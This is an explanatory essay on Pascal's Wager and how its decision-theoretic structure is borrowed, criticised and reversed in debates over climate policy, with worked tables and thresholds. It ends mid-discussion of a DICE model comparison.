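# Pascal's Wager and climate scepticism: how the analogy works and where it breaks down

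## What Pascal's Wager says

Pascal's Wager is an argument for living as a religious believer even when the evidence cannot show whether God exists. Blaise Pascal (1623–1662), a French mathematician and philosopher, set it out in notes that his editors published after his death as the *Pensées* ("Thoughts"). Pascal reasoned that if believing brings even a small chance of infinite happiness, it is worth any finite sacrifice.

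This was an unusual way to argue for religion. Anselm, Aquinas and Descartes had all tried to prove that God exists. Pascal thought little of such proofs and argued that believing is prudent whether or not anyone can prove the belief true. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, the philosopher Alan Hájek says that Pascal gives prudential reasons for belief, which concern what a person stands to gain, while his predecessors had looked for evidential ones.

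People on several sides of the climate debate have since borrowed the argument. The mainstream view in climate science is that human emissions are the main cause of recent warming and that continued emissions will cause serious harm. A climate sceptic doubts some part of that view. James Franklin, in *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory*, adapts an argument for religion by Arnobius, a Christian writer of about 300 CE, to carbon emissions. In his version, cutting emissions will have brought some inconvenience if the warnings about climate change prove groundless, but the world will lose much of its dry land if they prove true and nobody has acted. Others call climate policy a Pascal's Wager to criticise it as a costly bet on a remote fear. The argument can also be reversed, starting from a small chance that the sceptics are right. To judge any of these comparisons, we need to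 know what the original argument requires.

### The text

Pascal never finished the *Pensées*. The Wager comes from a fragment headed "Infinite—nothing", which survives as two pieces of paper crammed with corrections and afterthoughts. It is number 233 in the numbering from Léon Brunschvicg's 1897 edition, and 418 or 680 in more recent editions.

In the *Pensées*, Pascal argues that if there is a God, he has neither parts nor limits and so has nothing in common with us, which leaves us unable to know what he is or whether he exists. "Reason can decide nothing here," Pascal writes, and he pictures a coin landing heads or tails at the far end of an infinite distance. An imaginary opponent replies that it is then sensible not to bet, but Pascal answers, "It is not optional. You are embarked." A person either takes up a life that fosters belief or does not, and someone who puts off the question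 is not living such a life in the meantime.

Pascal then weighs the gains and losses, and first argues that betting on God risks nothing. The opponent objects that he may be wagering too much, since a devout life requires sacrifices that would be in vain if there is no God. Pascal answers with a calculation. If the chances are even and the stake is one life, a prize of two lives makes the bet fair, because half of two is one. With a prize of three lives it would be foolish to refuse, because half of three is one and a half. But the actual prize is "an infinity of an infinitely happy life", while "what you stake is finite". Pascal concludes that "you must give all", even with only one chance of winning against any finite number of chances of losing.

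Before Pascal, other writers had argued that religion is a good bet. Franklin quotes arguments close to the Wager from the French Jesuit Antoine Sirmond in 1637 and the English theologian William Chillingworth in 1638. Pascal went further than either in stating how a player should weigh the chances against the prize, and the philosopher Ian Hacking has called his argument "the first well-understood contribution to decision theory".

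### Expected utility, dominance and maximin

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. An example from *Decision Theory* (Hansson 1994), an introduction for students, illustrates its basic terms. Someone leaving on a trip has to choose between two acts, packing an umbrella or leaving it at home. Rain and dry weather are the two states, which are ways the world might be that the traveller does not control. Each pairing of an act with a state produces an outcome, and a number called the utility represents how much the traveller values that outcome.

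| | It rains | It does not rain |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 15 | 15 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 18 |

The umbrella is heavy, so the best outcome is to have left it behind on a dry day. Whether that is worth the risk depends on how likely rain is. A credence is a person's degree of confidence in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. With a credence of 0.1 in rain, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 15 and leaving it has (0.1 × 0) + (0.9 × 18) = 16.2, so leaving it is better. With a credence of 0.5, leaving it has an expected utility of only 9, so taking it is better. Taking the umbrella becomes the better choice when the credence in rain rises above one in six.

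Maximin is a different rule that doesn't use probabilities. Someone who follows it chooses the act whose worst outcome is least bad. Here the worst outcome is 15 with the umbrella and 0 without it, so they pack the umbrella however good the forecast. At a credence of 0.1, the two rules lead to opposite choices.

Dominance is simpler than either. One act dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. In the table above neither act dominates, because taking the umbrella is better in the wet and worse in the dry. If the umbrella weighed nothing, so that taking it was worth 18 in any weather, taking it would do just as well as leaving it on a dry day and much better on a wet one, and you could decide without a forecast.

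### The argument in three premises

Pascal's own claim that the believer loses nothing treats religion as a weightless umbrella. His opponent's reply is that the thing weighs something after all, and the argument that philosophers now call Pascal's Wager is the one Pascal gave in response. Hájek's statement of it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy starts from this table, in which *f₁*, *f₂* and *f₃* can be any finite numbers:

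| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | *f₁* |
| Wager against God | *f₂* | *f₃* |

He then sets out three premises:

1. Either God exists or God does not exist, a person can wager for God or against, and the utilities are those in the table.
2. Rationality requires a person to give God's existence a probability above zero.
3. Rationality requires a person to perform the act with the highest expected utility, when there is one.

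It seems to follow that rationality requires a person to wager for God. If *p* is the person's credence that God exists, the expected utility of wagering for God is (*p* × ∞) + ((1 − *p*) × *f₁*). This is infinite if *p* is above zero, because any positive number multiplied by infinity is infinite, and adding or subtracting something finite makes no difference. The expected utility of wagering against God is (*p* × *f₂*) + ((1 − *p*) × *f₃*), which is finite. Wagering for God therefore has the higher expected utility for any *p* above zero.

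A finite prize makes it easier to see where the credence went. Let *C* be the cost of a devout life if there is no God, and let *G* be how much better off the believer is than the unbeliever if there is one. Wagering for God has the higher expected utility when *p* × *G* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is to say when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *G*).

With a stake of 1 and a gain of 1, the threshold is one half, which is Pascal's case of the two lives. With a gain of 9, a credence above one in ten is enough, and with a gain of 999,999 the threshold falls to one in a million. However large a finite gain is, a doubter could still have a credence low enough to reasonably decline the bet. Only an infinite *G* lowers the threshold to zero, so that this doubter can no longer reasonably decline.

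An argument of this kind, in which the stakes are large enough to settle the choice at any probability above zero, is a Pascalian argument. In *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, Hájek (2003) thinks the Wager's great strength is that the exact probability doesn't matter, but he argues that the arithmetic of infinity behind this strength also makes the Wager invalid.

A person whose credence in God is exactly zero does escape the wager. Zero times infinity is zero by the usual convention, so the choice then depends on whether a devout life is better or worse than a worldly one in a world without God. Premise 2 is there to rule out a credence of zero. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, give the main reason for accepting it, which is that a credence of zero looks dogmatic because it amounts to complete certainty that there is no God, and few people could claim evidence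 that decisive. They also report the counterargument that in standard probability theory some possible events have probability zero, such as a radium atom's decaying at exactly noon, so a probability of zero need not mean that something is impossible.

### The dominance arguments in the same fragment

Readers often confuse the Wager with two other arguments nearby in the text. One is Pascal's opening argument: "If you gain, you gain all; if you lose, you lose nothing." If that is right, *C* is zero. Wagering for God then does better if God exists and equally well if he does not, so it dominates. It also meets a stricter condition, which Hájek calls superdominance, because the worst outcome for the believer is at least as good as the best outcome for the unbeliever. This argument works even if the reward is finite, as long as it is better than what the unbeliever gets.

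The other comes at the end of the fragment, where Pascal promises that the believer will be honest, humble, generous and a good friend, and will "gain in this life". Now *C* is below zero, because the devout life is the better one even if there is no God. As Hájek points out, this is hardly a wager any more. If Pascal's description of the two lives is accurate, even someone certain that God does not exist would have reason to live as a believer. The argument depends entirely on that description, which is very much open to question.

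The dominance arguments and the Wager proper both make a person's exact credence irrelevant, but in different ways. The dominance arguments rest on the claim that the bet has no downside, while the Wager proper relies on an infinite prize. Someone who says that cutting emissions would be worthwhile even with no warming at all, perhaps because the air would be cleaner, is making a dominance argument. Objections to infinite stakes do not apply to that argument, but it can be answered by showing that the cuts would have a net cost.

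Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, can also lead to Pascal's conclusion. It favours wagering for God if the misery that awaits the unbeliever is worse than a devout life lived for nothing. But the misery need only be slightly worse, and how good heaven is makes no difference. So someone who wants to avoid the worst case, on the climate or anything else, is not necessarily reasoning as Pascal did.

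### Five features of Pascal's bet

The climate analogy depends on five features of the original wager, and Pascal's mathematical argument rests on one of them, the infinite stakes. Pascal prepares for them before he mentions betting, by remarking that adding one to infinity leaves it unchanged. Hájek takes him to mean that salvation is the best thing possible and leaves nothing more to want. Some decision theorists deny that a utility can be infinite. If the prize is finite, the threshold formula applies again, and the bettor has to consider how likely the prize is.

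The bet also has only two states. "God is, or He is not" logically covers every possibility, but the table works only if everything under "God exists" carries the same reward for the same behaviour and everything under "God does not exist" carries a finite one. Pascal had the Catholic God in mind. The many-gods objection is that rival possibilities with equally large stakes favour opposite bets, so two states may be too few.

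Another feature of the Wager is the absence of usable evidence, though the calculation does not strictly require it. Because the prize is infinite, a person with a credence of 0.9 in God's existence and a person with a credence of one in a million get the same answer. Pascal did think that evidence existed. When his opponent asks whether there is any way of seeing the faces of the cards, he points to Scripture "and the rest", but the bet does not depend on examining them. According to an essay on the Wager in The Philosophers' Magazine, the argument is intriguing partly because most versions of it proceed without any assessment of the evidence for or against God.

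This is in some tension with premise 2. If reason really can decide nothing, a person might have no credence in God's existence at all, just as he might have none in a coin landing heads if he knows nothing about the coin. Hájek and Jackson observe that the calculation would then have no probability to use, so the Wager could not begin. Pascal needs a reader who cannot settle the question by evidence but still has some credence in God's existence.

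The fourth feature is that the bettor chooses a belief, or at least a way of life that leads to one. Interpreters disagree about which. Hájek and Jackson distinguish a "doxastic wager", which is believing in God, from an "acceptance wager", which is acting as if God exists or making a religious commitment. Franklin reads Pascal's conclusion as strictly about action, such as attending mass, which Pascal also recommends to those who find that they cannot believe. But Franklin adds that Pascal did not think outward behaviour alone could save anyone, and had attacked Sirmond for suggesting it. On Hájek's account, wagering for God is a course of action that continues until death. On any of these readings, the prize depends on what becomes of the bettor's own faith.

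Finally, the bettor chooses only for himself. Pascal addresses one reader, whose stakes are his reason, will, knowledge and happiness. The person who gives up the pleasures is also the one who stands to gain the eternity. His chance of winning does not depend on whether anyone else makes the same bet, so he does not have to persuade others to join him. Franklin thinks the strength of Pascal's version lies in its focus on a real person, someone in doubt in the Paris of 1660 who has to decide how to live.

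### What climate sceptics claim

Pascal's doubter doubts only that God exists, whereas a climate sceptic may hold one of the claims below and reject the rest. The claims bear on different parts of a decision table. Doubts about warming, its cause or the climate's response to carbon dioxide concern which state the world is in. Doubts about harm and expense concern the utilities, and a person can have them while accepting everything climate scientists report about temperature.

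- **No warming.** The world is not getting warmer over the long run, or the measurements are too poor to show that it is.
- **No human cause.** The world has warmed, but mostly for natural reasons. This is a dispute about attribution, the scientific work of establishing how much of observed warming is due to human activity.
- **Low climate sensitivity.** Emissions do warm the planet, but only slightly. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air.
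- **Mild harm.** The warming may be substantial, but its effects will be small, or people will adapt to them without great loss.
- **Mitigation that costs more than it saves.** Mitigation means cutting greenhouse gas emissions in order to limit warming. On this view the cuts would do more damage to human welfare than the warming they prevent.

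## Three ways the Wager is used in the climate debate

Pascal asked his reader to bet on God. Writers who apply the Wager to the climate replace God's existence with another claim, and the argument changes with the claim. Most often they use the mainstream view of climate change and urge doubters to cut emissions in case it is true. Critics of climate policy often accept this comparison and treat it as a reason to reject the policy. Less commonly, writers use the sceptic's own claim, arguing that governments should hold off because the scientists may be wrong.

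| Purpose of the comparison | What takes God's place | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| To persuade doubters | The mainstream view | Cut emissions even if you doubt it |
| To discredit climate policy | The mainstream view | Refuse a costly bet on a remote fear |
| To justify waiting | The claim that the scientists are wrong | Hold off on cutting emissions |

### Persuading doubters to act

The comparison is more than thirty years old. David Orr (1992) made it in *Pascal's Wager and Economics in a Hotter Time*, published in the journal *Ecological Economics*. Andy Crouch (2005) made it for a very different audience in *Environmental Wager*, a column for the American evangelical magazine *Christianity Today*.

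Crouch wrote that there was "no serious disagreement among scientists" about whether humans play a major role in warming. But he believed that the long fight over evolution had taught evangelicals to distrust scientists, so he offered them an argument that did not require trust in science. He credited it to an evangelical scientist he had spoken to. The argument is that if we act and the worst predictions turn out to be wrong, "we have little to lose", and we gain new technology, energy security and a more efficient economy. If we do nothing and the predictions are right, our descendants inherit a badly damaged world.

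Gerard Baker made the same case in a column for *The Times* of London that Jordan Ballor quotes at some length in *Pascal and Climate Change*. Baker wrote that if the warnings prove false, the world will end up with "improved energy efficiency and quite a lot of ugly windmills".

Both writers borrow Pascal's opening argument, that the believer has nothing to lose, and leave out the calculation with the infinite prize. A contributor to Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) does the same, recommending the Wager as "a simple and effective way to reason about contemporary problems like climate change". The contributor's quotation from Pascal stops just before Pascal begins to multiply the number of lives to be won by the chance of winning them.

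This is a dominance argument, so it fails if the cuts have a net cost. Baker conceded that the world might have to give up a lot of economic activity over the next fifty years, and that this made his bet slightly different from Pascal's. Ballor, a theologian, thought the difference was fatal. He objected that Crouch had ignored the damage that unduly restrictive regulations could do, and that the Wager works only for questions about "the eternal and the ultimate". The objection about regulations defeats the claim that there is nothing to lose, but it leaves open whether the possible loss from warming is bigger.

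In *Pascal's Climate Wager*, a 2022 article in the magazine *Philosophy Now*, Keith Tidman takes it as agreed that the climate is changing and sets up a bet about the cause. He argues that failing to act will be catastrophic if humans are responsible, while acting will cost comparatively little if they are not, and renewable energy will be worth having anyway. "No one needs to prove or disprove anything, scientifically or otherwise, before acting," he writes.

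Tidman's bet is aimed at people who doubt that humans are warming the planet, and it may well persuade some of them. It is less persuasive to someone who accepts that humans are responsible but thinks mitigation costs more than it saves, because Tidman assumes that mitigation costs little.

The investor Warren Buffett's version allows for a cost and includes a probability. A shareholder had asked his company, Berkshire Hathaway, which owns large insurance businesses, to report on the risks it faced from climate change. The board opposed the request, and Insurance Journal's *Berkshire Hathaway Balks at Reporting on Climate Change Risks* (2016) prints Buffett's reasons. He thought it "highly likely" that climate change was a major problem for the planet, but would not say "certain" because he had no scientific aptitude and remembered experts' predictions about Y2K, the computer fault that was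 supposed to cause havoc at the start of 2000.

Buffett compared climate change to Pascal's Wager. He argued that if there is even a 1% chance of "a truly major disaster", and waiting means passing a point of no return, "inaction now is foolhardy". Business Insider's *Warren Buffett says it's 'highly likely' climate change poses a major problem* quotes the rule he drew from this, which he called Noah's Law: "If an ark may be essential for survival, begin building it today".

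He was speaking as a citizen. According to Carrier Management (2016), a trade publication for insurers, he thought climate change was less likely to reduce the profits of Berkshire's insurance operations, and he advised shareholders to vote against the proposal.

A 1% chance of disaster justifies the cost of prevention only if the disaster would be more than a hundred times as bad as that cost. Buffett also allows that prompt action might have only a small chance of working. If that chance were one in ten, the disaster would have to be more than a thousand times as bad as the cost. He gives no figure for the harm or the cost, though such ratios are not absurd for a threat to civilisation.

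Buffett deliberately chose a low figure of 1%, since he thought serious trouble highly likely. Financial Advisor's *Why Buffett Doesn't Think Climate Change Is His Problem* complains that this badly understates the danger, and cites the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman, who put the risk of a catastrophe closer to 10%. At 10%, preventing a disaster would break even if the disaster were ten times as bad as the cost of preventing it. Raising the probability tenfold raises the amount worth spending tenfold, whereas in Pascal's calculation it would make no difference.

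### Greg Craven's decision grid

The best-known popular version of the argument came from Greg Craven, a high school science teacher in rural Oregon. In 2007 he posted a video on YouTube called "The Most Terrifying Video You'll Ever See". The nine-and-a-half-minute video shows a man drawing a diagram on a whiteboard (*A rural teacher with global reach*, The Christian Science Monitor). Nearly seven million people had watched it by the time Johnson (2009) interviewed Craven two years later for *30 Seconds with... Greg Craven*.

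Craven believed he had found a way around the scientific dispute. Mises Daily's *Must We Do Something, Anything, about Global Warming?*, a hostile review, quotes him as promising a conclusion that "even the most hardened skeptic and the most panicked activist can agree on". His diagram has four cells:

| | A: act now | B: do not act |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous warming is false** | Money wasted; at worst, a global depression | No harm and no expense |
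| **Dangerous warming is true** | Money well spent; disaster averted | Economic collapse, along with environmental and social catastrophe |

Craven argues that people can choose the column but not the row, because nobody knows for certain what the future will bring. The worst outcome in column A is a depression, while column B includes a depression and many other harms. He therefore recommends column A, and IEMA (2008), a British body for environmental professionals, quotes his conclusion that "the risk of not acting far outweighs the risk of acting".

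Although people usually call this a Pascal's Wager, the reasoning in the first video is maximin, since Craven compares only the worst outcomes.

**The cost of acting if warming is dangerous.** Craven drew a smiling face in the cell where dangerous warming is true and people act. Within weeks, a reader commenting on a post by the science blogger Bora Zivkovic (2007) asked him to erase it, arguing that if cutting emissions would cause a depression in a world without dangerous warming, it would also cause one in a world with it. Another reader replied that a depression was only the worst case, and that adapting to a warmer world might create enough work to end it, much as the Second World War had ended the Depression of the 1930s. The first reader was not persuaded, replying that "Nature does not give us refunds."

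The objector is right about the bookkeeping. Let *C* be the cost of acting and *L* the loss from unchecked warming, and suppose that acting prevents all of the loss. The grid then looks like this:

| | Act | Do not act |
|---|---|---|
| **False** | −*C* | 0 |
| **True** | −*C* | −*L* |

Not acting is better in the top row, so acting does not dominate. That was already true in Craven's version, but the smiling face made it easy to overlook. With the cost in both rows, column A is a certain loss, and only column B offers a chance of avoiding one.

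Maximin still favours acting as long as *L* is greater than *C*. For someone who goes by expected utility, acting is better when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the credence that dangerous warming is true, so the threshold is

*p* > *C* / *L*.

This is again the threshold formula for a finite prize, where those who act gain *L* − *C* if the danger is real.

**The missing probabilities.** A hardened sceptic may well have a credence below the threshold, and the grid gives that person no reason to change it. Eric James Stone illustrated the problem in a comment on Mary Robinette Kowal's *What's the worst that could happen?*, a post recommending the video. Suppose one option carries a 99% chance of losing $100 and another a 1% chance of losing $200. Someone who looks only at the worst case picks the first, although its expected loss is $99 and the second's is only $2. By the same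 reasoning, Stone says, everyone with a headache should see a doctor, because the headache might be the start of a pandemic.

Kowal answered that nobody knew the probabilities, since there is only one planet and no record of similar cases. A physician among her readers agreed, comparing the Earth to a patient with a very rare, very serious disease, whom a doctor should treat if there is a "not insignificant" chance that the diagnosis is correct. This approach is sensible in medicine, but it still depends on probabilities because the doctor has to judge which chances are insignificant. A climate sceptic who expects only mild harm will judge the chance of catastrophe to be insignificant.

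Mises Daily applied the same reasoning to the invasion of Iraq. If Saddam Hussein might have had weapons of mass destruction, and the worst case was bad enough, the grid would have justified invading without anyone examining the evidence. The reviewer then asks what "do something" means. Wearing a badge against global warming would count, and so would burning more coal. To explain why cutting emissions belongs in column A and burning coal does not, Craven needs the science that links emissions to warming, which he had hoped to leave out. The reviewer also calls that science a "politically motivated fraud", but the objection is good whether or not the science is sound, and it applies equally to Tidman.

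In December 2014 Dana Nuccitelli revived Craven's video in *Time is running out on climate denial*. He admitted that the video left out the probabilities but argued that they also favoured acting. He added that governments can relax a climate policy that turns out to be too strict, whereas many effects of warming are irreversible, a difference that Craven's grid cannot represent.

A few weeks later, William Connolley called the video "terrible" in *Greg Craven's viral climate 'decision grid' video*, a post on his blog Stoat. Connolley accepts that humans are warming the planet and says he is not arguing for doing nothing. He objected that the grid's smiling face was in the wrong place, and that Craven had justified pushing the bottom right cell to an extreme by having done the same to the top left, although the two are unrelated. He also said Craven was trying to "short-circuit, or evade,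 the cost-benefit analysis" by never estimating how likely the disaster was.

Connolley also compared Craven's grid with Pascal's cell by cell. In the usual Wager, the best outcome is to believe in a God who exists. In Craven's grid, the best outcome is to do nothing about a danger that isn't there, and successful action is worse. The two grids match only in the cell where a person bets against something real, where the loss is so large that it might as well be infinite. Connolley doubted that this was true of the climate. Recalling the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, he put the damage at perhaps 10 to 20% of world output by 2100, which is a very large loss but not large enough to make every other number in the grid irrelevant. He also remarked that nobody believes in God because of Pascal's Wager, so nobody was likely to favour climate action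 because of the grid.

Craven seems never to have answered Connolley directly, but he had addressed much of this years earlier. According to Futurismic's *Climate change explained through probability and risk*, his first video drew more than 7,000 replies, and he spent four months of his spare time working through the criticisms. He then released a second video, "How It All Ends", along with many supporting videos. Freethought Blogs' *A lesson in risk management* (2007), a post on the follow-up, notes with relief that Craven now calls it bogus to treat the two rows as equally probable.

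Craven's 2009 book, which Connolley says he had not read, corrects the grid. New Humanist's *What's the Worst that Could Happen* reports that the cell for acting on a real danger now includes some short-term damage to the economy. The book also asks readers to estimate how likely each row is by ranking their sources from most to least credible and seeing which side has the better ones. According to John Roeder's review for the American Physical Society, Craven put scientific societies near the top, together with organisations speaking against their usual bias, and found very few of either arguing against action. He concluded that dangerous warming was far more likely to be true than false.

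This argument is better than the one in the video, and more ordinary. Readers now have to judge the scientific dispute after all, even if they do it by weighing institutions. The ranking also doesn't quite give them the number they need, which is the probability of the collapse in the bottom right cell, to be multiplied by *L*. One commenter on Freethought Blogs had already pointed out that "A credible threat doesn't mean it's a probable threat". Scientific societies can make it reasonable to believe that warming is dangerous without saying how likely that collapse is.

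### The Wager as a criticism of climate policy

Craven's supporters tended to take the comparison to Pascal's Wager as an accusation and deny that it applied. Opponents of climate policy use the comparison as a criticism, though they disagree about what is wrong with the Wager.

Rand Simberg's *The Precautionary Principle and Global Warming* (PJ Media, 2009) objects that nobody has worked out what the protection would cost. Simberg calls Pascal the original advocate of the precautionary principle, a family of rules for taking protective action against serious harm before its causes are fully established. He criticises the columnist Tom Friedman, who had written that he buys insurance against any irreversible and potentially catastrophic problem with even a 1% chance of occurring. Simberg says he buys insurance too, but only at a price in line with the size of the loss multiplied by its probability.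 He thinks there is "not just an excellent chance, but almost a certainty" that most of the proposed remedies are worse than the warming.

Simberg's test for insurance is the expected-utility threshold in different words, so he accepts the form of the argument and disputes the numbers. His test is also a little strict, because insurers have to charge more than the average payout to stay in business, and people still buy policies because they want protection from ruin.

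Where the probabilities are unknown, Simberg recommends minimising regret, which is the difference between how things turned out and how they would have turned out had you chosen best. Suppose the inconvenience of carrying an umbrella is 3 if it rains and 4 if it stays dry, and the inconvenience of leaving it at home is 5 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. Under maximin you would carry it, because the worst inconvenience is then 4 rather than 5. But the most you can regret is 4 if you carry it and 2 if you don't, so under the regret rule you would leave it at home.

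He does not fill in the numbers for the climate. On the corrected version of Craven's grid, people who act can regret at most *C*, and people who do nothing can regret at most *L* − *C*. The regret rule therefore favours acting whenever the disaster would cost more than twice as much as preventing it. It supports Simberg only if the remedies would cost more than half as much as the disaster, which would be true if he is right that the remedies are worse than the warming.

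*Pascal's Green Wager*, an article in the American religious magazine *First Things*, criticises an argument by the economist Paul Krugman. He had written in *The New York Times* that "a significant chance of utter catastrophe" should count for more in climate policy than the most likely outcome. The article replies that Pascal needs infinite rewards and punishments to outweigh very small probabilities, and that even the catastrophe Krugman describes is not an infinite stake. It adds that both arguments consider only one end of the probability curve. Pascal's, for example, ignores the possibility that God might reward disbelief. The article concludes that the trouble with global warming is that it is "an incompetent religion".

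The point about infinity is correct, but Krugman called catastrophe a realistic possibility, not a very unlikely one, and said that current projections came too close to it. An argument that starts from a significant chance of an enormous finite loss can succeed without infinity, because multiplying the probability by the loss already gives a large expected loss.

The probabilities themselves are the target of The Federalist's *Pascal's Wager For The Global Warming Religion* (2016). It responds to a report from the Global Challenges Foundation, which had claimed that an average American is more than five times likelier to die in a "human-extinction event" than in a car crash. The report counted any event that killed over a tenth of humanity. Pascal, in The Federalist's account, discovered that anything looks big if you multiply it by infinity, and environmentalists have discovered that "you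 can make anything look big if you multiply it by extinction". But imagining a disaster does not give it a probability. The essay is especially scornful of the foundation's 9.5% chance of extinction within a century, and takes the decimal as a sign that someone made the number up. (It may only be compound arithmetic: a risk of one in a thousand each year comes to 9.5% over a hundred years.)

The comparison with Pascal is unconvincing if the foundation's figure is right, because extinction would then not be a remote possibility. If the figure is wrong, the problem is the evidence for it. The Federalist also objects more generally that anyone who counts the chance of a climate disaster must count the chance that restricting fossil fuels will prolong poverty, which kills people too. This is a fair demand, and a complete expected-utility calculation would include both risks.

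Lucas Bergkamp's *Decision theory and the doom scenario of climate catastrophe* (2016) makes the most detailed comparison of the four. In the essay, published on the climate scientist Judith Curry's website, he argues against Martin Weitzman's theorem that a small chance of unlimited loss can justify unlimited spending now. Bergkamp sees the same assumption in Pascal's Wager, with hell in place of climate catastrophe. He cites several economists who rejected Weitzman's conclusion. Gary Yohe and Richard Tol argued that the same reasoning would apply to every issue with some potential for catastrophe, making it impossible to set priorities. William Nordhaus listed biotechnology, asteroids and alien invaders among the other possible catastrophes, and stressed that governments can correct their policies as they learn.

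Bergkamp then identifies two differences between the arguments. Belief in God is a private decision that costs society almost nothing, whereas preventing a climate catastrophe takes enormous collective spending, which countries will be tempted to leave to others. Also, nobody can gather evidence about how probable God's existence is, whereas we can learn more about the climate through research. His opponents may reply that some chance of infinite loss will always remain, however good the research. Bergkamp calls this a belief, not a fact, and compares it to Carl Sagan's story of a dragon that nobody can detect, which might as well not exist. He concludes that this kind of faith is harmless in religion, but that spending society's resources on it would be irresponsible.

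The two differences Bergkamp points out are real, but the one about evidence counts against his conclusion. If research can show how probable a climate catastrophe is, believing in one need not be a matter of faith, and Sagan's dragon is a poor comparison. He also describes the theorem as an attempt to make belief in catastrophe rational, but his footnote states it as a claim about how much people would be willing to spend. His essay gives good reasons to distrust an argument for unlimited spending, but it does little to weaken Buffett's argument, which needs only a finite disaster and a probability.

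### Waiting because the scientists may be wrong

The argument for waiting begins from the possibility that climate science is mistaken. One example is *Climate Science Is Not Settled*, a 2014 essay in *The Wall Street Journal* by the physicist Steven Koonin. Koonin accepts that human influences could have serious consequences for the climate, but he doubts that science can yet predict how much the climate will change over the coming century. He thinks choices about energy should draw on such a prediction. The Conversation's *When should we act to reduce our greenhouse gas emissions* quotes him as saying it will take many years to collect the data needed to isolate the human contribution. "The science is urgent," he writes, because the climate may change faster than our understanding improves.

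The Conversation interprets this as advice to hold off on cutting emissions, and as a claim by Koonin that acting on climate change and being wrong would be worse than failing to act strongly enough.

Koonin thinks the uncertainty is large and that better information would lead to better decisions, which is a common reason for putting off any expensive choice. This is not yet a Pascalian argument, because he does not present his doubts as unlikely to be right. The usual reply is that waiting also does harm. Inside Climate News' *Uncertainty Can't Be an Excuse for Climate Inaction, Researchers Argue* reports that the climate scientist William Kellogg told members of Congress in 1980 that decision-makers "cannot indefinitely delay taking actions" because of gaps in the science.

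Suppose a sceptic concedes that emissions are probably harmful and claims only a 5% chance that they do little harm. Small probabilities often have no bearing on what to do. A badly infected wound has a small chance of healing by itself, but a doctor treats it anyway because an unnecessary course of antibiotics is a minor loss. To turn the 5% into a Pascalian argument for waiting, the sceptic must also hold that cutting emissions needlessly would be a disaster great enough to outweigh the much likelier harm from warming. In a VoxEU article that discusses Pascal, the economists Rick van der Ploeg and Armon Rezai also start from a small chance that emissions are not to blame, and their answer also depends on how bad each mistake would be.

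Some opponents of climate policy do claim losses on that scale. Econlib's *Climate Agnosticism* expresses uncertainty about the climate, but also fear that a battle to prevent warming would bring "tyranny and lost prosperity for perhaps generations". It suggests that adapting to a warmer world might be much cheaper for most people. If the table includes a loss that large, even a modest chance that the cuts are unnecessary could count heavily against them.

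Others expect the cuts to be far cheaper. *On eve of climate march, Wall Street Journal publishes call to wait* (2014), a reply to Koonin, cites a report estimating that the world would need to spend $90 trillion on infrastructure over the following fifteen years in any case, and that choosing low-carbon technology would add less than 5%. That is under $4.5 trillion, before counting any savings from better health. This is a lot of money, but it would not be ruinous if spread across the whole world over fifteen years.

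Forecasts of economic ruin are also uncertain. The columnist Bret Stephens warned against claiming total certainty about climate science and demanding "abrupt and expensive changes in public policy". ProPublica published a reply pointing out that the same criticism applies to anyone certain that cutting emissions will cause economic disaster.

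## What follows if the sceptics have a small chance of being right

Once a sceptic puts a number on the chance that the scientists are wrong, anyone can work out how much that chance should change climate policy. The sceptic's claim becomes one state in an ordinary decision table, with a finite payoff for each act.

The historian of science Naomi Oreskes told Living Lab Radio that Pascal inspires her thinking about climate change. Her book *Why Trust Science?* puts Orr's 1992 argument into algebra and, unlike Craven's grid, includes the fact that some damage will happen even if the world cuts its emissions. Let *C* be the cost of mitigation, *L* the loss from unchecked warming, and *R* the loss remaining after mitigation.

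| | Cut emissions | Do not cut emissions |
|---|---|---|
| **Mainstream view true** | −*C* − *R* | −*L* |
| **Mainstream view false** | −*C* | 0 |

With a credence of *p* in the mainstream view, the expected cost of cutting emissions is *C* + *pR*, and the expected cost of doing nothing is *pL*. Cutting emissions is therefore better when

*p* > *C* / (*L* − *R*).

The threshold is the cost of mitigation divided by the damage it avoids. If mitigation costs 2 and reduces the damage from 10 to 2, a credence above one in four is enough. If it costs the same but reduces the damage only to 6, the credence has to be above one half.

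People who agree about the evidence can still have very different thresholds. Someone who thinks cleaner air alone would repay the cost has a threshold of zero. For someone who expects much the same damage whatever governments do, *L* − *R* is close to zero. If *C* is larger than that, even certainty about the mainstream view would not justify the cuts.

### A climate model with the warming taken out

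To calculate a threshold from the formula, we need figures for the costs and the damage. Van der Ploeg and Rezai (2017) made a detailed attempt to supply them in *The Agnostic's Response to Climate Deniers*, using DICE, a model of the world economy and the climate that the economist William Nordhaus and his colleagues have revised several times since about 1990. In DICE, economic activity produces carbon dioxide, which warms the planet, and warming reduces economic output. People can give up some consumption now to cut emissions, and so have more to consume later. Van der Ploeg and Rezai tested a worldwide carbon price, a charge on each ton of carbon dioxide, with governments returning the revenue to the public.

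Van der Ploeg and Rezai ran two versions of the model. In the standard 2013 version, emissions cause warming. In the other, they set industrial emissions to zero in the equation for atmospheric carbon, so burning coal doesn't affect the temperature. Warming then peaks at 1.3°C under any policy, because of gases already in the air.

The altered version differs from the original only in assuming that further emissions will not warm the planet. It therefore represents a sceptic who denies that warming, but not one who expects low climate sensitivity, mild harm or ruinous costs.

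Where emissions do cause warming, the temperature eventually peaks at 7°C without a carbon price and at about 3.3°C with the best one. The table shows how much better off the world is than in the worst case, as a percentage of current world GDP:

| | Price carbon | Do not price carbon |
|---|---|---|
| **Emissions cause warming** | 17% | 0% |
| **Emissions do not cause warming** | 34% | 41% |

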